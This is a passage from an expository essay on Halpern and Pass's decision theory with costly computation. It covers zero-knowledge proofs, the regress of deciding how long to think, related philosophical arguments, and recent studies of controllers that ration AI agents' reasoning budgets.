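Their second example does need an exchange. The informant multiplies two large primes and sends the product. The informant then reveals the secret number if the decision maker replies with the two factors, and otherwise ends the conversation. If computation is free, this conversation is also worth 99. If factoring costs the equivalent of 60, it is worth 39. If factoring costs more than 99, the decision maker should ignore the informant and guess, so the conversation is worth nothing.

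This is why the value of conversation doesn't reduce to the value of information once computation has a cost. Without that cost, we could take each way of conducting the conversation, calculate the value of reading the resulting transcript, and pick the highest. In the factoring example, the best transcript contains the secret number, so reading it would be worth 99. But the decision maker has to find the two factors to produce that transcript, and the value of reading it doesn't include the cost of finding them.

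### The value of a faster computer

Halpern and Pass define a faster computer as a new complexity function *C*′ in place of the old one, *C*. It is at most a *p*-speedup if, for every machine, state and type,

*C*′ ≤ *C* ≤ *p*(*C*′).

The first inequality means that no run's cost rises, and the second limits how far it can fall. If *p* doubles its input, for example, a run's cost can fall by at most half. The value of a *p*-speedup is how much the best achievable expected utility rises when costs fall as far as *p* allows and everything else stays the same.

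In the safe example, a computer twice as fast could try 2^21 combinations before the deadline. The extra speed doubles the chance of success and is worth about $0.95, the same as learning one digit. A computer 2^20 times as fast is worth $999,999.05, the same as learning 20 digits. For someone who already knows the 20 digits, the faster computer is worth nothing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The same comparison between information and computing speed gives a new way to describe zero-knowledge proofs, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover can show that a large number is the product of two primes without revealing the primes.

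Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, describes a simple proof about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and sends it to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 right answers in a row is less than one in a million.

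The verifier already knew which graph they had picked, so they learn from the prover's answers only that the prover can tell the graphs apart. The verifier could have written the transcript alone, by picking a graph, shuffling it and filling in the right answer. A program that does this is called a simulator. A proof is zero-knowledge if there is an efficient simulator for every strategy that the verifier might use.

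This simple version works only if the verifier follows the rules. A verifier who sends some other graph might learn something new from the reply, as Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson designed a more elaborate version that prevents this. They also found a way to turn any conventional mathematical proof into a zero-knowledge proof of comparable size.

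The standard definition of zero knowledge is too loose for someone who cares about every step of computation. Pass gives the example of a verifier who usually takes *n* steps but takes *n*^50 steps in 1% of conversations. Under a worst-case definition, the simulator could take *n*^50 steps every time. Talking to the prover would then usually save the verifier an enormous amount of work, even though the proof counts as zero-knowledge.

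Micali and Pass therefore introduced *precise* zero-knowledge proofs, which compare the simulator's running time with the verifier's in each conversation. A proof has precision *p* if the simulator needs at most *p*(*n*, *t*) steps to produce a transcript in which the verifier takes *t* steps, where *n* is the length of the statement. If the precision is 2*t*, a verifier who takes a million steps in a conversation with the prover could have produced what they saw in at most two million steps without the prover.

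### Why the prover is worth no more than a faster computer

Halpern and Pass's Theorem 3.6 states that talking to the prover in a zero-knowledge proof with precision *p* is worth no more than a *p*-speedup. It applies to decision problems that meet these conditions:

- The decision maker already knows what the statement is and that it is true, so the theorem covers only what the conversation adds to that knowledge.
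- The decision maker has no uncertainty about what any machine outputs or costs.
- The decision maker never prefers more computation to less, if the action is the same.

Halpern and Pass leave the proof to a full version of the paper, but the main argument is short. Any machine that the decision maker might use to talk to the prover can be replaced with one that runs the simulator to produce a transcript without the prover, then takes the action that the original machine would have taken after that transcript. The simulated transcripts have the same probabilities as the real ones, so the actions do too.

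The replacement differs from the original machine only in running time, taking at most *p*(*n*, *t*) steps where the original would have taken *t*. A *p*-speedup can reduce this to *t* or less, and since the decision maker never prefers more computation, they do at least as well as with the prover. This holds for every machine that could take part in the conversation, so the best the decision maker can do alone on the faster computer is at least as good as the best they can do with the prover on the old one.

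Suppose a factory makes many safes, each with a public number printed on it. The number determines the combination, but the only way to find the combination is to try the possibilities. The decision maker must choose a machine before seeing which safe they will get. Someone who knows the combination then gives a zero-knowledge proof, with precision 2*t*, that a working combination exists. By the theorem, this conversation is worth no more than a computer twice as fast, which is worth about $0.95. An informant who read out 20 digits would be worth about a million dollars.

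The condition about uncertainty is strong. A real person may not know that the simulator exists, or may doubt that it works, and could then learn something from the prover that they would not have worked out alone. The theorem also does not cover a decision maker who doubts the statement itself. Someone about to use a number in a code could find it very valuable to be convinced that the number is the product of two primes.

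The argument above also requires the simulated transcripts to have exactly the same probabilities as the real ones, a property cryptographers call *perfect* zero knowledge. Many protocols guarantee only that no efficient program can tell the two apart, so a version of the theorem for them would have to allow for small errors.

Precise proofs exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Pass constructed some with a precision proportional to *t*. *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, by Pandey, Pass and colleagues, comes close to this even for a verifier who holds many conversations at once and mixes up the order of the messages. The simulator's running time grows only slightly faster than the verifier's, whereas in the best earlier protocols of this kind it could grow with the square of the verifier's running time.

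## Can a limited agent, human or artificial, apply the theory?

To use any of these measures, the decision maker has to know which machine is best, and the theory does not count the work of finding out. In the prime bet, this work was small because there were only three machines to compare. But someone who may use any algorithm has infinitely many to compare, including excellent primality tests they have never heard of. Finding the best one could take far more work than testing the number.

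Halpern and Pass acknowledge in their game theory paper that "we do not charge the players for computing which machine is the best one". They consider this appropriate for players with enough experience, from experiments or theoretical analysis, to know how every machine behaves on all the relevant inputs. This assumption fits an accountant preparing their hundredth tax return better than someone facing a new kind of problem, who has more reason to wonder how long to think.

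In the 2010 paper, the decision maker may be unsure how machines behave but still needs a probability for events such as a machine halting within 10,000 steps. Halpern and Pass note that "calculating such probabilities itself involves computation", and that calculating utilities may too. Even if the complexity function includes the difficulty of finding an algorithm, the theory doesn't count the computation the decision maker uses to compare algorithms.

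Halpern and Pass suggest letting the machines compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions. A decision maker might then start with a range of probabilities and narrow it by computing. This would require a new definition of the best choice, such as the action with the best worst case. Suppose the chance that a number is prime lies somewhere between 20% and 70%, and the utilities are 10 for a right answer, −10 for a wrong one and 1 for passing. At worst, "prime" has an expected utility of −6 and "not prime" −4, so the decision maker should pass. Alternatively, the decision maker could start with a few machines and give up some utility to consider more. In both cases, the decision maker still has to decide when to stop.

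### The regress of choosing how to choose

Savage saw this problem in 1954. He suspected that any formal treatment of calculation as an act a person must decide on "leads to fruitless and endless regression". To decide whether to calculate, the person must first think about whether it is worthwhile. That thinking also takes effort, so they should first consider whether to do it, and so on.

Icard discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 reply that people could count the cost of thinking up to some level and ignore the cost of the last decision, which is usually tiny. For example, a scientist might spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing a method for a computation that takes hours. Icard agrees about the scientist, but points out that we would still like to know when the last cost is small enough to ignore.

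A simulation by Icard gives one case in which deciding how much to compute is worth the extra computation. Agents faced random decision problems with utilities between 0 and 100. Before choosing, they could draw samples from a probability model of their situation, and each sample reduced their utility by 1.5 on average. Seven agents always drew the same number of samples. An eighth used a simple rule to draw one sample when the deduction per sample was large and up to 15 when it was small. Using the rule incurred the same deduction as one extra sample. Over 100,000 runs, the eighth agent averaged 68.5, compared with 67.4 for the best of the others.

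An agent can therefore benefit from deciding how long to think, even after accounting for the computation that decision takes. But the regress stopped here because Icard supplied the rule, so the agent did not have to find it.

### An argument that calculating never pays

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* (2017), set out an argument that costly calculation is never worthwhile. Someone at a fork can go left, go right, or calculate which way has the higher expected utility and then take it. The outcome depends on whether the world is in a state called Bright or one called Dark. The argument has four premises:

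1. The value of going left is the average of its utilities in Bright and Dark, weighted by their probabilities. The same is true of going right.
2. Going left after calculating has the same outcome as going left directly, except that it is slightly worse because of the cost of calculating. The same is true of going right.
3. The value of calculating is the average over four cases, in which the world is Bright or Dark and the calculation leads left or right.
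4. Where the calculation leads is independent of whether the world is Bright or Dark, because it depends only on the person's own probabilities and utilities.

So calculating is worth a weighted average of the two directions' expected utilities, minus its cost. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two, so taking the better direction without calculating is always better. Suppose left is worth 10 in Bright and 0 in Dark, right is worth 0 in Bright and 6 in Dark, and the states are equally likely. The expected utility is then 5 for left and 3 for right. If calculating costs 0.5, an agent that calculates goes left and has an expected utility of 4.5, while going left at once is worth 5.

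The fourth premise does not hold in Halpern and Pass's model, because a machine's output can vary with the state, and the states include unsettled mathematical facts. In the prime bet with even odds, answering "prime" or "not prime" at once is worth 0 on average. An accurate test outputs "prime" in exactly the states where the number counts as prime, so running it is worth 10 minus its cost. If the test's output were independent of whether the number is prime, it would be right half the time, and running it would be worth 0 minus its cost.

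Schwarz's own example is harder to answer, because arithmetic can't reveal whether the world is Bright. To apply the model, we have to treat the unknown fact as *which direction has the higher expected utility*. Suppose the person hasn't done the sum, and thinks it equally likely that left is worth 5 and right 3 or the other way round. Going either way immediately is then worth 4 to her, and calculating is worth 4.5. The argument compares calculating with the better direction, even though she doesn't yet know which one that is.

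However, 4 and 4.5 are also expected utilities, so she would have to calculate them too. Schwarz considers a reply of this kind, in which people compare calculating with other ways of deciding, such as trusting their instincts. If they must choose a way of deciding before each choice, they must also choose how to make that choice, and so on. If they can stop somewhere, why can't they stop at the beginning and go left?

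When a reader mentioned Halpern's work in the comments, Schwarz called it a version of this reply and doubted that it "gets at the heart of the problem". Schwarz thought it more promising to look at the uncertainty about what algorithms will output. That seems right, because in the model someone with suitable beliefs about algorithms can rationally calculate, but there is no account of how a limited person should arrive at those beliefs.

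### Probabilities for unfinished computations

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) criticize the use of probabilities for these beliefs. One topic in the survey is how to predict what a reasoner with limited computing power can do. An AI system that infers people's wishes from their behaviour would need to know this. If a law student with a poor memory fails an exam, for example, the system shouldn't conclude that the student didn't want to pass.

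Critch and Krueger think that no satisfactory theory of limited reasoners exists. They name Halpern and Pass among those who still use probability to model the outputs of unfinished computations, despite warnings in *Do the Right Thing*, a 1991 book by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Russell and Wefald observed that this approach treats a computation as a random experiment even when its outcome is fully determined.

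They also warned that estimates made in limited time, which Good had called "dynamic probabilities", cannot obey the standard laws of probability. Those laws require logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, but discovering that two statements are equivalent can take a lot of computation. Someone who has not worked out that 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001 might think that 1,000,001 has an even chance of being prime, while being certain that 101 × 9,901 is not prime.

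The result of a calculation can have a probability even though it isn't random, because probability here measures what a person knows. If a coin has already landed under a cup, a person who can't see it should still bet at even odds. Icard follows Good in treating a dynamic probability as a present estimate that further thought may change, much as new evidence would. Critch and Krueger themselves favour the "logical inductor", a 2016 model by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that also assigns probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements.

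Including impossible states partly addresses the other warning, because the probabilities of all the states still add up to 1 even when equivalent statements have different probabilities. But it also allows almost any belief. Under the theory, someone who is 99% sure that 1,000,001 is prime should answer "prime" at once and expect to earn 9.8.

Logical inductors do better here, because their beliefs approach the laws of probability over time and they learn to predict programs with good calibration. But Critch and Krueger note that the theory does not yet give useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

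### Leaving the choice to a designer or to experience

One way to stop the regress is to have somebody else choose the program. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any that its hardware could run in its environment. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long fails this test. Russell and Subramanian don't ask the agent to work out how much thinking is ideal for each decision, because that is often harder than the decision itself.

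Bounded optimality is close to Halpern and Pass's model, since both look for the program with the highest expected utility. But a bounded-optimal agent doesn't need to know that its program is the best, because its designer does the searching. A week of design matters little if the program will make a million decisions. Halpern and Pass's theory is also most convincing when a programmer chooses a routine for repeated use. It is less helpful to a person who faces a single bet and has no designer.

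In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer object that designing bounded-optimal agents is generally hard, and that the designer may run into the same problems as the agent. They propose that an agent should instead learn from a long series of decisions. In their main example, one option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under the standard theory, the agent should work out the digit, but this is probably infeasible, so taking the 0.6 seems to be the sensible choice.

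Halpern and Pass's model gives this answer if the decision maker thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, which makes the bet worth 0.5. Computing the digit and choosing accordingly would earn 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.8, so computing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.2. But a decision maker who starts out 70% confident that the digit is 1 should take the bet, and the model provides no grounds for objecting.

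Oesterheld and colleagues do give a reason, if the agent faces many such bets. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates what it will earn. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its earnings on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis's recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

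Suppose each round uses a later digit of π and offers a different sure amount. A hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount is always accurate. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises just under 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet yields at least that much on average. The agent's estimate therefore has to rise to at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure amount. The agent must not overestimate, so it also has to earn that much. To do so, it must almost always bet on the digit when the sure amount is below 0.5 and take the sure amount when it is above 0.5.

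The agent can choose badly for any finite number of rounds before it starts choosing well, so the criterion gives no guidance to someone who will face the bet once. Halpern and Pass cover only one-off decisions and name series of decisions as a next step. Oesterheld and colleagues think nobody could do much better in general. They also think there can be no theory of how best to spend, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

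### How hard the best choice can be

The economist Yi Liu (2026) gives a precise version of this pessimism in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Liu's decision maker knows the process that produces the evidence, such as how a company prepares its accounts, but has no table of how likely each result is in each state. After seeing the evidence, the decision maker must choose the action with the highest expected utility.

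Liu proved that no efficient algorithm can do this for every such process, unless one action is best in every state, in which case the evidence doesn't matter. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture which implies that no efficient algorithm can tell whether most inputs to a logic circuit make it output 1. The result holds even with only two possible pieces of evidence.

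Settling for an approximate answer may not help. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each action is worth 10 in one state and 5 in the other. Someone who ignores the evidence and always takes the same action gets at least half the best achievable expected utility. If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even 51% of that best after every possible piece of evidence.

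These are worst-case results, so particular problems may still have good shortcuts. They do mean that letting Halpern and Pass's machines compute their own probabilities would not produce an efficient method for all problems. Liu also found an exception for cases where the number of possible pieces of evidence is small enough and the decision maker only needs, with high probability, to perform well on average. The decision maker can then simulate the process many times and rely on the resulting frequencies.

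### AI agents that ration their reasoning

Halpern and Pass do not discuss AI agents as such in the 2010 paper, but their framework fits a language model that can reason for a shorter or longer time before answering. In their terms, the question is the type, each reasoning setting is a machine, and the complexity is the price of the text the model generates. The decision maker could be the user, the developer, or a program that controls the model. In the runs with reasoning that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) covers, reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost, and higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy.

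Suppose short reasoning costs 1 cent and gives the right answer 80% of the time, while long reasoning costs 10 cents and is right 95% of the time. If a right answer is worth *v* cents and a wrong one nothing, short reasoning is worth 0.8*v* − 1 cents on average and long reasoning 0.95*v* − 10. Long reasoning is better when 0.15*v* is more than 9, which means a right answer must be worth more than 60 cents. If a wrong answer also does harm, long reasoning is better when the value of a right answer plus the cost of that harm is more than 60 cents.

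The model also gives the value of knowing which questions are hard. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and long reasoning solves every question that short reasoning does. Using long reasoning on every question earns 85 cents a question on average. A controller that knew what each question needed would use short reasoning for 80% of them and long reasoning for 15%, and skip the 5% that neither can solve. It would spend an average of 2.3 cents a question on reasoning and earn 92.7 cents after that expense. This is 7.7 cents more than long reasoning earns, so even a perfect controller is worth running only if it costs less than 7.7 cents a question.

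Developers can estimate these accuracies from test runs. This partly answers where the probabilities should come from, as long as new questions resemble the test questions.

In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that chooses between a short and a long reasoning allowance before each action in a multi-step task. In their memory tests, an agent has up to 20 rounds and a total budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens (pieces of text). The short allowance is up to 128 tokens and the long one is up to 1,024, so using eight long allowances in full would use up the budget. During training, the agent finishes a task twice from the same point, once with a short allowance at that point and once with a long one. The controller learns to predict the difference in the final result and in total computation. It then chooses the long allowance when the predicted benefit outweighs a penalty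 for using up the budget.

The table shows how often the agent succeeded with the controller and with fixed settings.

| Test | Tasks | Always short | Always long, if budget allows | With controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (key-value) | 155 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory (vector) | 155 | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory (summary) | 155 | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 126 | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
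| Retail service | 40 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 500 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

In programming, the agent solved only one more problem with the controller than with constant long reasoning, but it used 50.6% fewer tokens. Long reasoning was better in one of the memory tests. The controller has fewer than 5,000 trainable parameters and a small text encoder, while the model it controls in these tests has 31 billion parameters. As in Hacking's example, the last decision takes little computation compared with what it controls, and the developers pay for the training. Yan and colleagues present their method as an improvement on other ways of rationing a model's reasoning. It shares Halpern and Pass's idea of weighing computation against results, but does not use their framework.

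Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, tested a simpler rule for agents that edit software. The agent estimates which files and steps an edit needs, makes the smallest plausible attempt, and looks further only if a check fails. It succeeded in all 121 simulated edits, at 85% lower cost than an agent that first gathered as much context as it could, but only 16% lower cost than one that already adapted its reading to the task. They connect their work to research on bounded rationality but do not mention Halpern and Pass there.

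An agent has more to decide on longer tasks. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly reasons about what to work on next. With three leading models and four benchmarks, this agent did better than the alternatives in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of the gain may have come from doing more computation rather than from choosing it better.
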